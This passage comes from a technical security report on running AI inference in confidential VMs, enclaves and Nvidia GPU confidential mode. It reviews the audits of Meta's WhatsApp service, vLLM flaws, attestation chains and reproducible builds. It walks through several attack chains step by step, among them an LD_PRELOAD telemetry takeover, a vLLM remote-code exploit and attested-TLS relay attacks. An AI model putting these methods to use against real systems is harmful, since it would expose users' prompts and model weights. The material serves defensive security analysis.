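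None of the 28 problems was a new flaw in AMD's or Nvidia's hardware. Trail of Bits concluded that they lay in implementation and deployment, not in the basic idea of a TEE. But the team didn't attempt physical attacks or review the chipmakers' firmware and drivers, so the audit provides little evidence about how secure the hardware is.

The nine guest findings are the most relevant to the size of the guest. Two of the three serious ones were unmeasured inputs: a settings file for a telemetry service and the ACPI tables used in the BadAML attack. In the third, the guest switched on the GPU's confidential mode but never verified the GPU's attestation, so a malicious device could have posed as the GPU and recorded everything sent to it.

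The other six were less serious:

- The host could use virtual input/output ports to supply data that the guest might load into its memory.
- When the guest's check on its model files failed, the main service started anyway.
- A startup script could copy files to the wrong place if their names contained a line break.
- The server loaded models in a file format that can contain hidden code.
- The guest's encryption libraries were out of date.
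- The guest kernel didn't use its defences against Spectre, a type of attack that exploits the processor's habit of running instructions ahead of time.

A smaller boundary would have prevented at most some of these flaws. An enclave would have had no ACPI tables or input/output ports to attack, but it would still have needed an encryption library, code to load the model and a check on the GPU.

Meta fixed eight of the nine completely. For the ninth, it updated one of the two encryption libraries but kept an older version of the other, OpenSSL, because the newest version made the service much slower and Meta saw no relevant way to exploit the known flaw. Across the whole audit, it fixed 16 findings fully and four partly. The eight it left unfixed were all of low or informational severity.

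The security firm NCC Group audited the same service separately. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, report 21 findings from 115 person-days of work. Two of the three findings they considered most notable match problems on Trail of Bits' list. In the third, which is not on that list, the guest activated network cards it didn't need whenever the hypervisor supplied them, opening a route for private data to leave. Meta fixed this too, but only one of the two expert teams listed this serious configuration flaw, which suggests that a full Linux guest is hard to check completely.

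### A telemetry service that could take over the guest

The telemetry flaw shows how a management agent can fail inside a CVM. Meta's telemetry service sends out measurements of the system's health, one of the jobs that a cloud provider's agent normally does. Hess and colleagues explain how a person with access to the host could have used it to read users' messages:

1. The host gives the guest a virtual disk that contains settings, certificates and other files. The launch measurement doesn't cover this disk.
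2. The attacker adds a harmful program to the disk, with a name that makes it look like one of the expected data files.
3. The attacker also edits a settings file to include LD_PRELOAD, a Linux variable that makes a program load extra code when it starts.
4. A startup script in the guest copies both files into place.
5. The telemetry service starts with full administrator rights and loads the attacker's code. That code replaces the main service with an altered copy that sends out users' data through the logs.

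Users' phones would still have received a valid attestation report, because the measured software was unchanged. A similar service in the guests with GPUs read its settings in the same unsafe way.

This flaw lets a hostile host read guest memory that the CVM's hardware would otherwise protect. It would hardly matter on an ordinary virtual machine, where the host can already read the guest's memory.

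A smaller telemetry service wouldn't have helped if it had read the same file. Meta restricted the file to a fixed set of variables, with short values that contain only letters, numbers and a few symbols. Hess and colleagues recommend not passing outside data through environment variables at all.

This was one company's telemetry service, and it didn't accept commands. A cloud provider's general agent often accepts them, so its normal functions can be as dangerous as a bug. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest not installing such agents inside virtual machines. They also point out that the provider's own control system can still shut down, copy or reconfigure a machine from outside. In a CVM, attestation can reveal some of those changes, but only if the remote party checks the relevant settings.

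### Logins, logs, containers and keys

Remote login is the easiest service to judge. Anyone who gets administrator access through it can read the weights and the prompts, and in the Heckler attack a host could sometimes get past the password check. Removing the login program closes the main route but may leave a virtual serial port, which connects the guest's text console to the host. Meta's production image disables automatic login on that console, and Hess and colleagues recommend checking that the kernel doesn't print its startup messages there either.

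Logs can reveal prompts even without an attack, and an intruder can use them to send data out, as in the telemetry attack. The faulty startup script followed links when it copied files, so a link on the host's disk could have made it copy a private encryption key to a place where a log might include it.

Hess and colleagues reviewed Meta's early plans for running applications in containers and warned that containers offered only partial protection. An attacker who escaped from a container could take over the program that reports which containers are running, then use it to send users false measurements and hide the break-in. A log folder shared between a container and the rest of the guest might give an attacker another way out. The reviewers recommended restricting containers' system calls, blocking outgoing requests and refusing to load any package without a valid entry in the public log.

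The key client is small and communicates with only one server, but it handles the key to the weights. If the key server accepts old attestation reports, an attacker who steals the client's private key and the matching report just once can send that report from any computer and receive the weights' key. WhatsApp's app had this weakness in its connection to the CVM because the report didn't include a fresh random value from the phone. Meta has since added one for every connection.

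A well-written key client also can't protect the weights if the key server is poorly secured. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the model owner's cloud administrator account, changes the key service's policy and decrypts the weights without touching the guest. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key server offline except when a guest needs to load the weights. An enclave needs a key server too, so this risk is the same in all the designs.

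### Flaws in vLLM

vLLM, the inference server in Meta's guest, has more than 3 million downloads a month, according to OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk*. In February 2026, its developers disclosed a flaw, CVE-2026-22778, that let a remote user run commands on the server. NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, lists versions from 0.8.3 up to the fix in 0.14.1 as vulnerable.

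The attack combined two bugs:

1. The attacker sends a broken image. The image library produces an error message that contains an address in the server's memory, and vLLM returns the message to the attacker.
2. The attacker sends a link to a harmful video. When the server decodes it, a bug in the decoder for the JPEG 2000 image format writes past the end of a buffer.
3. The attacker uses the leaked address to turn this memory error into control of the server.

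Operating systems load programs at random addresses, so an attacker normally has to guess a program's address. The first bug leaks information that reduces the possibilities from about 4 billion to about eight.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) says that the attack works on servers running a video model, and that by default vLLM doesn't require a login. On the example machine, a paying customer could send the harmful request even if the server required one.

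A CVM would not have protected against this, because the attacker's commands would run inside the guest, in the program that handles everyone's prompts and uses the decrypted weights. The launch measurement wouldn't change, so users' devices would still trust the server. Putting vLLM in an enclave wouldn't have protected against it either.

Leaving out features would help more. The WhatsApp app that Bakos Lang and colleagues reviewed sends message text and captions to the model, but no images or video, so an attacker would first have to get Meta's other software to pass a video link to vLLM. An operator whose model handles only text can remove the video and image decoders, which shrinks the inference server just as removing drivers shrinks the kernel.

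Suppliers can also attack the inference server through the model files. The WhatsApp service originally loaded its models from Python "pickle" files, which can run code when loaded. Meta let outside reviewers inspect these files only under a confidentiality agreement. Hess and colleagues warned that attackers can hide harmful code in them from reviewers. Meta solved this by moving to vLLM, which doesn't load models from pickle files.

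Later versions of vLLM had related problems. NVD's *CVE-2026-22807 Detail* describes one in which the server ran Python code from a model's folder at startup, even if the operator had not allowed it. Version 0.14.0 fixed this. Another flaw, which NVD (2026) added in June, came from a security check written as a Python "assert" statement. In optimized mode, Python skips these statements, so a harmful model could run code on the server. Version 0.22.0 fixed this flaw.

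An attacker can exploit either of these flaws without a prompt. The attacker could be someone who can tamper with a public model that a company downloads, or a model owner who wants to read customers' prompts. The guest can block the first kind of attacker by checking the model files against an approved hash, but this check won't stop a model owner who also decides which hashes to approve.

### Whether the inference server outweighs the rest

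The vLLM flaw supports an important objection to shrinking the guest. The inference server processes hostile prompts and uses the weights in every design, so a smaller operating system still contains the most exposed program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also write that the program inside the TEE must be able to decrypt both the weights and the users' inputs. Anthropic's loader design works around this by keeping most of the inference server away from decrypted data, but some trusted code must still handle that data.

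Against a remote user, the objection is largely right. Against a hostile host, it is only partly right, because the host can attack the other services as well. Suppose each of the first seven components in the table has a 1% chance of exposing the secrets in a year, and the inference server has a 5% chance. These are invented values, and they leave out the kernel. If the failures are independent, a host that can reach everything succeeds with probability

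1 − 0.99⁷ × 0.95 ≈ 11%

Removing disk encryption, remote login, the management agent and the container runtime leaves three of the seven and lowers the probability to 1 − 0.99³ × 0.95, or about 8%. This assumes the guest no longer stores secrets on disk. For a remote user who can reach only the inference server, the probability is still 5%.

The WhatsApp audit fits this pattern. An attacker needed access to the host or its devices to exploit any of the three serious guest flaws, so an ordinary user couldn't have exploited them. But the audit can't show which part of the guest is riskier overall, because the team didn't fully analyse the model-serving software.

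The inference software can also leak prompts to the host without any break-in. WhatsApp's server splits text into tokens with a program that looks up each piece in a table, at a location that depends on the text. A host that watches the processor's cache closely might work out the words. Hess and colleagues didn't attempt this attack, and they suggested splitting the text on users' phones instead of on the server. Meta had not resolved the issue when the audit ended. An enclave running the same program could leak prompts in the same way.

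The rest of the guest also affects what an attacker can do after taking over the inference server. If the guest blocks outgoing connections and the attacker can send data only through the server's answers, at 1 MB a second, copying a 140 GB model takes about 39 hours, long enough for an operator to notice the unusual traffic. Copying a prompt of a few kilobytes is almost instant. Limits on outgoing data therefore protect the weights much better than they protect prompts, and unneeded network cards or an open log channel can let data bypass those limits.

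Similarly, containers may stop an intruder from reaching the rest of the guest, but they can't stop a compromised server from reading the prompts it handles or changing its answers to other users. To reduce that risk, the designer has to divide the server itself. For example, a separate process could decode images and video without access to the weights or other users' prompts, so that a flaw like the one in vLLM's decoder would expose much less. In an ordinary CVM, the guest kernel enforces that separation, which is a reason to keep a kernel in the guest even when the designer removes most of the services.

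## Whether AI accelerators require the whole virtual machine

An AI company that runs its models on Nvidia's protected GPUs currently has to trust a whole operating system. The GPU exchanges encryption keys with a driver that runs inside the operating system's kernel, so leaving the kernel outside the trusted boundary would expose the keys. This requirement comes from how Nvidia built its software, and a different driver, or a chip that decrypted the weights itself, could work with a much smaller trusted program.

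### The path of the weights

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) follows a model that its owner has packed into an encrypted container image. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the later steps for Nvidia's H100 by intercepting traffic between the driver and the GPU. Together they give this path:

1. **Storage.** The weights sit in ordinary cloud storage in encrypted form, and nobody can read them without the key.
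2. **Guest memory.** After attestation, the CVM decrypts the weights in its private memory, where the inference server, the guest kernel and any service with administrator rights can read them.
3. **Shared buffer.** Nvidia's software in the guest encrypts the weights again, with a key it shares with the GPU. It places the result in memory that the host can also access.
4. **PCIe link.** The ciphertext crosses the connection between the processor and the GPU.
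5. **GPU memory.** An engine on the GPU decrypts the weights into a protected region, where the GPU's cores can use them.
6. **Links between GPUs.** A large model spreads over several GPUs, which exchange data as they work. Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, sends this data unencrypted. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts it.

The weights are therefore readable in guest memory and in GPU memory. Chrapek and colleagues note that the H100 doesn't encrypt its memory, although Blackwell does. A firewall on the H100 keeps the host out, so an attacker would have to probe the memory inside the chip's package, an attack that Nvidia's threat model excludes.

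The readable copy in guest memory can be short-lived, because the guest could erase it after loading the model onto the GPU. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured encrypted transfers to one B200 GPU at about 10 GB a second, so a 140 GB model would take at least 14 seconds to load. But erasing the copy would do little against an attacker who later took over the kernel, because the guest keeps the keys for transfers in both directions and could copy the weights back from the GPU.

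### Four ways to join a TEE to an accelerator

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe four arrangements. All require trust in the accelerator's hardware and firmware, but they differ in how much software on the CPU can read the weights.

| Arrangement | How the weights arrive | Trusted software on the CPU |
|---|---|---|
| Decryption only inside the accelerator | The accelerator gets the key itself, after its own attestation | None on the inference machine |
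| A protected CPU program re-encrypts | The program decrypts the weights, then encrypts them for the accelerator | The program, and any operating system in the same TEE |
| Only the TEE can reach the device | The program sends plaintext over a connection that the hardware or hypervisor reserves for it | The program, and the hypervisor if it enforces the rule |
| The whole virtual machine is the TEE | Any software in the guest can send plaintext | The guest's kernel, drivers and services |

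Decryption inside the accelerator gives the smallest boundary. The CPU would only pass along ciphertext, so its software wouldn't need a TEE. But the accelerator would have to do all the processing of secret data. Current inference servers read each new token back to the CPU and schedule the next operations there, so developers would have to move that work onto the chip. The accelerator would also have to reject commands to export the weights, since otherwise untrusted CPU software could use them to extract the weights.

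The last two arrangements are for accelerators that have no confidential mode or don't use it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that they are "not airtight", because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted. On SEV-SNP and TDX, treating the whole virtual machine as the TEE doesn't protect the accelerator by itself, because an ordinary device can use only the memory that the guest shares with the host. Gu and colleagues explain that the host's administrators can also read an Nvidia GPU's memory over the PCIe link when the GPU is not in confidential mode. Treating the whole virtual machine as the TEE therefore works only if something else prevents the host from accessing the accelerator. Amazon's hypervisor does this, but customers have to trust it.

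Nvidia uses the second arrangement in the table. Pattern Labs and Anthropic don't specify what kind of TEE the CPU program needs. In principle it could be a small enclave, but Nvidia's implementation runs the program in a CVM.

### How Nvidia's confidential mode works

Before a GPU accepts secret data, it and the CVM go through several steps. Gu and colleagues describe them for the H100, and Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, outline the same sequence:

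1. The machine's operator switches the GPU to confidential mode, which takes effect at the next reset.
2. The driver in the CVM sends the GPU some of its firmware. A security processor on the GPU checks Nvidia's signature before running it.
3. The driver and the GPU carry out a key exchange and agree on a master secret. On the H100, they derive 44 keys from it, with separate keys for different engines and directions of travel.
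4. A verifier program in the CVM asks the GPU for its certificates and a signed report. It checks that the certificates lead back to Nvidia and that Nvidia hasn't revoked them. It then compares the report's measurements of firmware and settings with Nvidia's reference values.
5. The verifier or the user marks the GPU as ready, and the driver starts accepting work.

Every later transfer carries an authentication code and uses a counter that both sides advance, so the host can't alter data unnoticed or replay an old message. The GPU also blocks the host from its protected memory and most of its control registers. Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's 16 MB register area as a hostile host might. About 8% of the positions returned a value outside confidential mode, compared with 0.02% (1,042 positions) in confidential mode. Nvidia hasn't published what most of its registers do.

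The guest's software has to verify the GPU and enforce the result. The GPU's ready setting is only a record that the driver keeps, according to Nvidia's operations guide, and software in the guest can switch it on without checking anything. Meta's guest had this kind of flaw before its audit because it used the GPU's confidential mode without verifying the GPU.

A remote party can require proof that the check took place. Patidar and colleagues describe how the Targon service, which rents out AI servers owned by strangers, has the guest put the GPU's report inside its own TDX report. The key server checks both before the machine can receive customers' work. But the processor signs whatever the guest puts in that field of the TDX report, so the combined report is only as reliable as the guest software that assembled it. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes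 a remote service that checks the CPU's and GPU's evidence together, after which the model owner sends the key for the weights into the CVM, never directly to the GPU.

### Supported processors and direct memory access

Nvidia's *Release Notes* for its confidential container system list SEV-SNP on AMD's Milan and Genoa processors and TDX on Intel's Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids, but not SGX.

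| GPU | GPUs that one CVM can use | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 (Hopper) | One, or all eight in the server | Unencrypted |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | One, or up to eight | Encrypted |
| RTX Pro 6000 (Blackwell) | One | Not applicable |
| Rubin, in the NVL72 rack | 72 GPUs and 36 of Nvidia's own Vera CPUs form one protected system | Encrypted |

VentureBeat reported that Nvidia announced the NVL72 at the CES trade show in January 2026, and Nvidia's product page now lists Rubin among the platforms that support confidential computing.

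The container system also requires the operator to put every GPU on a server into confidential mode. A CVM that uses several GPUs must have all of the server's GPUs. An operator with a model that needs eight GPUs therefore can't divide it among eight small guests, and one compromised kernel exposes the whole model.

Copying through shared memory was still the normal method in mid-2026. The alternative is to let the GPU read and write the CVM's private memory directly, while hardware at both ends encrypts the PCIe link. AMD calls its version SEV-TIO. The processor, the GPU, any switch between them, the firmware and the driver must all support direct access. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur presented it as a future option for Blackwell, and Nvidia (2025) described all its supported modes as using bounce buffers in shared memory. Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM*,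 posted Linux code for the second of four planned phases of support, with secure memory access by devices left to the third. The B200 that Asad and Grunseid tested in June 2026 still used shared buffers.

Giving the GPU direct access to the guest's private memory would make transfers faster, but it wouldn't remove the driver from the trusted code. It could also increase the damage from a flaw in the GPU's firmware. The processor currently confines the GPU to shared pages, so a malicious GPU can't read the rest of the guest's memory.

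### The driver as trusted code

Nvidia's driver has two main parts. One runs in the guest's kernel with full kernel privileges. The other belongs to CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs, and runs inside the application. The kernel part negotiates the master secret and gives the CUDA part its keys. An attacker who compromises the kernel part can access everything in the guest, while one who compromises the CUDA part can access whatever the inference server can.

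The driver's interfaces indicate its complexity. Gu and colleagues identified 1,588 types of command that the kernel part can send to the GPU's control processor, and six separate routes for data between the CVM and the GPU. Nvidia has published the source code of the kernel part, but most of the firmware and the CUDA part remain closed, so Gu and colleagues could not determine whether the CUDA route was secure. Encryption also uses OpenSSL, a general-purpose library. When Asad and Grunseid copied 8.25 GB from a B200 to the guest, the data passed through OpenSSL in about 17,500 pieces.

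Three of the four attackers can use the driver in different ways:

- **A hostile host** carries the messages between the driver and the GPU. It can't read or forge their contents, but Gu and colleagues found that most of the information about each message was unencrypted. By changing the markers that show where a queue begins and ends, the host might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands. The driver also has to talk to the device before the verifier has checked it, so a fake GPU could send it malformed data.
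- **A remote user** can't reach the driver directly. But an attacker who has taken over the inference server can, because the server needs the driver to do its work. The system-call filter that restricts the server has to leave this route open, which makes the driver a likely way from the server into the kernel.
- **A supplier** is already inside. Nvidia writes the driver, the firmware and the reference values that the verifier uses, so users who trust the GPU have to trust Nvidia for all of these.

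An operator with legitimate access gains little from the driver that administrator rights in the guest don't already provide.

Patching the driver can change the expected measurements of the GPU as well as the guest's measurement, because the GPU's firmware comes bundled with the driver. Nvidia's August 2025 release didn't support running newer CUDA versions on older drivers in confidential mode, although Nvidia supports this on ordinary servers. An operator who must update either CUDA or the driver quickly may therefore have to update and test both.

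The earlier risk model left out the GPU driver. Suppose the driver has a 2% chance of exposing the secrets in a year, the same invented value used for the kernel. The combined risk from the management agent, kernel, driver and inference server is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 9.7%. Removing the agent lowers it to 8.8%. Removing the kernel as well would lower it to 6.9%, but the operator can't do that while the driver depends on Linux.

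### Google, Amazon and AMD

Nvidia's competitors offered less protection on their chips at the beginning of 2026. In a survey of public documentation, the blogger elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, found that only Nvidia's accelerators had a confidential mode of their own:

- **Google's TPUs** had secure startup and a hardware identity in their seventh generation, but no memory encryption on the chip. A Google representative confirmed at an October 2025 workshop that TPUs didn't yet support confidential computing. Google DeepMind had listed "TPUs with confidential compute capabilities" under the highest security level in its safety framework in May 2024.
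- **Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia** also had no memory encryption comparable to Nvidia's, so they depend on Amazon's hypervisor for isolation.
- **AMD's Instinct GPUs** had no TEE on the chip. They can work with SEV-TIO, but security then depends on the processor and the link, and the GPU doesn't protect the data by itself.

AMD makes one of the two main CVM technologies, but SEV-TIO is a feature of its CPUs. Using it to extend a CVM to a GPU doesn't give that GPU the internal firewall that Nvidia's has.

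This matters to AI companies that use several kinds of chip. Anthropic runs its models on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, so attackers can look for its weights wherever the protection is weakest. On a chip without a confidential mode, shrinking the guest still helps against remote users and operators, but it can't stop a host that has another way to read the chip's memory.

### Whether the driver has to stay in the guest kernel

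Nvidia's confidential mode can operate without a CVM, although Gu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it couldn't. In October 2026, Nvidia launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets a model's developer run on a dedicated server with no virtual machine, according to the Chinese news site 新浪网's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). The developer controls all the software on the server, and the company that owns the hardware stays outside the trust boundary. But Nvidia's documentation states that the developer's own host software and administrators "remain trusted". The option doesn't shrink the trusted code, because it replaces a guest operating system with a host operating system.

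It seems possible to pair the GPU with a much smaller SGX enclave instead of a whole virtual machine, because an enclave can follow the key exchange protocol and keep the keys secret. The obstacle is the kernel part of the GPU driver, which needs privileges that an enclave doesn't have. If it runs outside the enclave, the untrusted kernel gets the keys.

Nvidia could divide the driver differently. A small trusted part would check the GPU, exchange keys and encrypt data, while the rest would stay in the ordinary kernel and manage memory, power and errors. The GPU's copy engines encrypt everything that leaves the protected region for ordinary memory, so a kernel without the keys could read only ciphertext. But the kernel would still manage the GPU's memory, and if compromised it might be able to give an attacker's program access to the part that holds the weights. The trusted part would therefore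 also have to check how GPU memory is assigned.

Researchers tried several ways to protect GPUs before Nvidia had a product. Gu and colleagues summarise four:

- Graviton changed the GPU's command processor. Its designers could test it only by emulation, because Nvidia's hardware is closed.
- HIX changed the connection between the CPU and the GPU, but didn't protect against physical attacks on the PCIe link or GPU memory.
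- SAGE needed no new hardware. It used an SGX enclave to verify the GPU and establish a trusted starting point on it.
- Honeycomb analysed GPU programs when they were loaded and checked that they were safe to run.

SAGE is the best evidence here that a small enclave can be the trusted software paired with a GPU. None of the four systems is a drop-in replacement for the driver that today's inference servers use.

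The trusted part of a divided driver could also run at a more privileged level inside the CVM, where the kernel cannot access it. Its speed would depend on how often the inference server had to call it. Asad and Grunseid built a small test program that imitates a language model generating tokens and sends the GPU about 181 separate jobs per step. Confidential mode added about 12 microseconds to each job, which made a step take 2.4 times as long. When the program recorded the whole step in advance and sent it as a single job, the slowdown fell to 4%.

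The same method would keep a protected driver fast. A call into a protected program takes about 12 microseconds in NestedSGX, so 181 calls would add about 2.2 milliseconds, or 34%, to a confidential step of 6.4 milliseconds. The recorded step takes 2.6 milliseconds and would need only one call, which would add less than 0.5%. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from different machines and leave out the driver's other work, but they suggest that speed is not the main reason to keep the driver in the guest kernel.

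Existing inference servers can avoid most of the overhead of confidential mode. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, well-configured servers lost 1–3% of their throughput, while poorly configured ones lost 30–40%. Nvidia's own tests on B300 GPUs found losses of 1.0–7.5%. Losses were higher for training on eight GPUs, at 10–13%, because the GPUs exchange so much encrypted data.

Even a divided driver would leave CUDA and the code that runs the model inside the boundary. For now, the practical way to reduce the trusted code is to give the GPU to a guest that does almost nothing else. Anthropic's loader design suggests a similar approach. The loader's virtual machine would still need a kernel and a GPU driver, but the rest of the inference server would run elsewhere, so an attacker who took over that part would not be inside the loader's virtual machine.

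## Whether outsiders can check what runs inside

Outsiders can usually check the hash of the software in a TEE, but they can rarely trace that hash to source code that someone has read. In a 2026 study of 115 TEE projects, researchers could rebuild the software and get the published hash for only ten. A CVM has more layers to check than an enclave, although the study found no clear sign that CVM projects do worse.

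### What the hash leaves out

Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, describe three steps that a user's trust depends on. First, attestation ties the running service to a particular binary, the compiled form of a program. A measurement alone provides only this step. Second, someone reads the source code and judges it safe. Third, someone compiles that source again and gets the same measurement, which shows that the binary came from it.

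One hash covers the initial pages of an SGX enclave's program. The original SGX fixed an enclave's memory layout at startup. SGX 2 dropped this restriction, as ANSSI notes, so an enclave can now add unmeasured memory, as a CVM can.

A CVM's launch measurement often covers little more than the firmware. In the chain that covers the rest, each stage can record the next component's hash in a register before starting it:

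new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next component)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values. Software can only add to the register, so a harmful program can't erase the record of its loading. TDX has four such registers, but SEV-SNP has none, so later records usually go into a virtual TPM.

| Layer | What checks it | How unapproved software can get in |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Processor or TDX module | The cloud provider supplies it and may not publish the code |
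| Kernel, command line, initial file system | Firmware | The remote party doesn't check every value |
| Main file system | Software in the initial file system | The chain stops at the kernel |
| Applications | Software in the main file system | An update tool or operator loads them later |
| Settings, scripts and model files | Often nothing | The host or a supplier provides them |

The chain also depends on the software that does the recording. An attacker who takes over the kernel after startup can load programs without recording them, and the registers will still show the approved values.

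*CCxTrust* (Shang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) combines the processor's report with one from a TPM that measures software while the guest runs. This can reveal a program loaded after the guest starts. It may still miss an attacker who exploits a flaw in an approved program, because the program's file, and therefore its hash, doesn't change.

In October 2025, ANSSI judged that customers could not verify the whole chain on any cloud provider's CVMs. Providers often didn't let customers review the firmware or add their own certificate to it. The virtual TPM's code was also closed, and some providers ran it outside the CVM, beside the hypervisor. Enclaves were generally better, because some cloud services let customers control all the code inside. But many enclave products include a library operating system that nobody has independently verified. ANSSI added that customers with enough expertise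 and a whole physical server could already close the gaps in a CVM's chain. A large AI company could probably do this.

### Releasing a key to an approved hash

Suppose a company stores its encrypted weights in the cloud, and its key server gives the key only to CVMs with measurement A. Someone then publishes a kernel flaw that lets a hostile host take over the guest.

1. The company builds an image with the patched kernel. Its measurement is B.
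2. A second team rebuilds the image from source and also gets B.
3. The company adds B to the key server's list, which now accepts both A and B.
4. The company restarts its machines in batches with the new image.
5. When the last machine has moved, the company removes A from the list.

Until step 5, the patch doesn't protect the weights from a hostile host, which can still start the old image, get the key and use the published flaw. If attackers are already using the flaw, the company may have to remove A first and accept an outage while it builds B.

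Removing A doesn't take the key back from machines already running the old image. The company has to shut those machines down or make them attest again regularly, and a hostile host may ignore a request to shut down. Changing the key afterwards may not help, because the host could have kept a copy of the encrypted weights that the old key still decrypts.

The list of approved measurements can also grow quickly. Two firmware versions, three machine sizes and two images could require 12 entries during the changeover. An SGX enclave needs no new entry for a kernel patch. However, both enclaves and CVMs need a minimum version for the processor's firmware, since a host could otherwise return to an old version with known flaws. *TLS and TEEs*, by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, describes a policy of this kind for Cocos AI, a platform on which several parties can compute on shared data inside a CVM.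 The policy sets minimum firmware versions and the expected hashes of the bootloader, kernel and initial file system.

A simpler policy is to accept any image with the developer's signature. The key server then doesn't need a new hash for each patch, but it must check a version number, because old images still have valid signatures. Anyone who steals the signing key can approve their own code.

The company must decide where to run the key server as well. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three options:

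- **The cloud provider's key service** is the most convenient, despite the risk that an intruder changes its release policy.
- **A separate machine owned by the company** avoids that risk, but the company has to build a secure key server and check attestation reports correctly itself.
- **A service inside the TEE** means that the key never leaves protected memory, which RAND's two highest security levels effectively require.

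The third option makes patching harder. Some CVMs have no suitable permanent storage, so the service may have to hold the key in memory and never stop. To patch it, the company would have to pass the key to a new version while the old one was still running, much as Signal does with its users' secrets.

### Rebuilding 115 projects

Few projects allow the independent rebuild in step 2. Wilde and colleagues took 95 projects from a public list of open-source SGX software and 21 from Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces, with one project in both. All had been active since January 2020.

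Of the 115 projects, 88 (77%) were missing public source code, a public reference (a measurement or a finished binary), or both. For the other 27, the researchers followed the developers' instructions to build the latest release and compared the measurements. Two wouldn't compile. Seven matched using public information alone, and three more matched after the developers supplied missing details. In total, ten matched, which is 8.7% of all the projects and 37% of the 27.

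| Cause of failure | Projects |
|---|---|
| Missing details about the build, which the developers later supplied | CCF, Gramine, Marblerun |
| Software components that were unavailable or that nobody could identify | Safeheron Arweave, SGXSSE, Ternoa |
| Secret or one-off data inside the measured program | Secret Network (SGX version), MongoDB-SGX, Nginx-SGX |
| Unknown, because the developers didn't reply | 11 projects |

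Small details can change a hash. The binary of CCF, Microsoft's framework for shared ledgers, depended on the name of the folder on the company's build server. MongoDB-SGX and Nginx-SGX created a new certificate during each build, so no two builds could match. The developers could have avoided this by adding the certificate after attestation. Most of the causes the researchers identified have similarly ordinary fixes.

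The data allow only a rough comparison between enclaves and CVMs. The table leaves out academic prototypes, none of which were reproducible, and two projects that didn't specify their hardware.

| Technology | Projects | Rebuilt to the same hash |
|---|---|---|
| SGX (enclaves) | 65 | 6 (9.2%) |
| SEV-SNP (CVMs) | 14 | 4 (28.6%) |
| TDX (CVMs) | 3 | 0 |

Wilde and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among the three technologies (p = 0.099). Combining the two kinds of CVM gives 4 out of 17, or 24%. By the same test, a gap that large between CVMs and enclaves would arise by chance about one time in five.

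All four SEV-SNP projects that published both source and reference matched without help. This is evidence against one developer's claim to the researchers that the amount of code in a CVM makes reproducibility "virtually impossible to guarantee". Two of the four, CCF and Secret Network, also had SGX versions that the researchers couldn't reproduce from public information. Their developers seem to have paid more attention to reproducibility when they moved to CVMs, and that attention may matter more than the hardware.

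Secret Network's TDX version shows that a longer chain is harder to check. The launch measurement and one of the four extra registers matched, but the other three didn't, and the researchers never found out why.

The choice of build tools made a clearer difference. Bazel, Nix and Yocto can fix the exact version of every component. Three of the seven projects that used one of them were reproducible, compared with only three of the 57 projects with no specified build system.

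Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 SGX developers, and only one called reproducibility a priority. That developer said customers often lose interest when they learn what checking involves. Another said one full-time employee had spent five or six weeks making a project reproducible, which is little work for a company protecting valuable weights.

### What a public log adds

Most users will never rebuild an image, but a few experts can do it and publish the result, and a public log lets everyone confirm they are using the image the experts checked. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, Apple publishes every production build of its Private Cloud Compute software in such a log, and users' devices communicate only with servers whose measurements match an entry.

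A log of this kind usually arranges its entries in a tree of hashes under a single top hash. To prove that an image is among n entries, the log's operator supplies about log₂ n hashes, or 20 for a million entries. Outside observers compare copies of the top hash to check that everyone sees the same log and that no entry has disappeared.

Without a log, a company could secretly direct one user to a server running a special image that copies prompts. If the user's device accepts only logged images, the company has to enter the harmful image in a permanent public record, where an expert could find it months later. The risk of being caught may deter a company even if few people read the code. A log helps much less with accidental flaws, which nobody was trying to hide.

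Experts can't inspect software from a log of hashes alone, so the company must also publish the source code or at least the binaries. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the model's owner and the cloud provider could share the source privately, but users would then have to trust them both. Publishing source code can help attackers. One developer told Wilde and colleagues that releasing the source of an urgent fix reveals the flaw before everyone has installed the fix.

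Old images stay in the log permanently, so users' devices and key servers need a separate rule for which entries are still safe.

Public logs are more useful for protecting prompts than for protecting weights. The weights' owner usually controls the image and the key server, so it doesn't need to prove anything to the public. Its main worry is an intruder in its own build system, which a second team can expose by rebuilding the image on separate machines.

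### Connections to the wrong machine

Even if the hash is right and experts have read the code, the user may be connected to the wrong machine. TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet connections, starts with a handshake in which the two sides agree on their encryption keys. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, usually during this handshake. In 2026, researchers described two kinds of attack on attested TLS.

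In a diversion attack, someone who controls the network redirects a connection to another machine. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses Intel's design and a proposed internet standard. Both check what software a server runs but not which server it is, so any TEE running the same software will pass. An attacker who has broken into one TEE anywhere could divert other people's connections to it.

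In a relay attack, the client receives a genuine report but sends its data to the attacker. Miladinovic and colleagues, who work on Cocos AI, explain how this could happen in their system:

1. The client sends a random number.
2. The CVM creates a fresh pair of keys. It gets an attestation report containing a hash of the public key and the random number, and puts the report in its certificate.
3. An attacker in the middle, who has stolen the CVM's private key, passes the certificate to the client and completes the handshake in the CVM's place.
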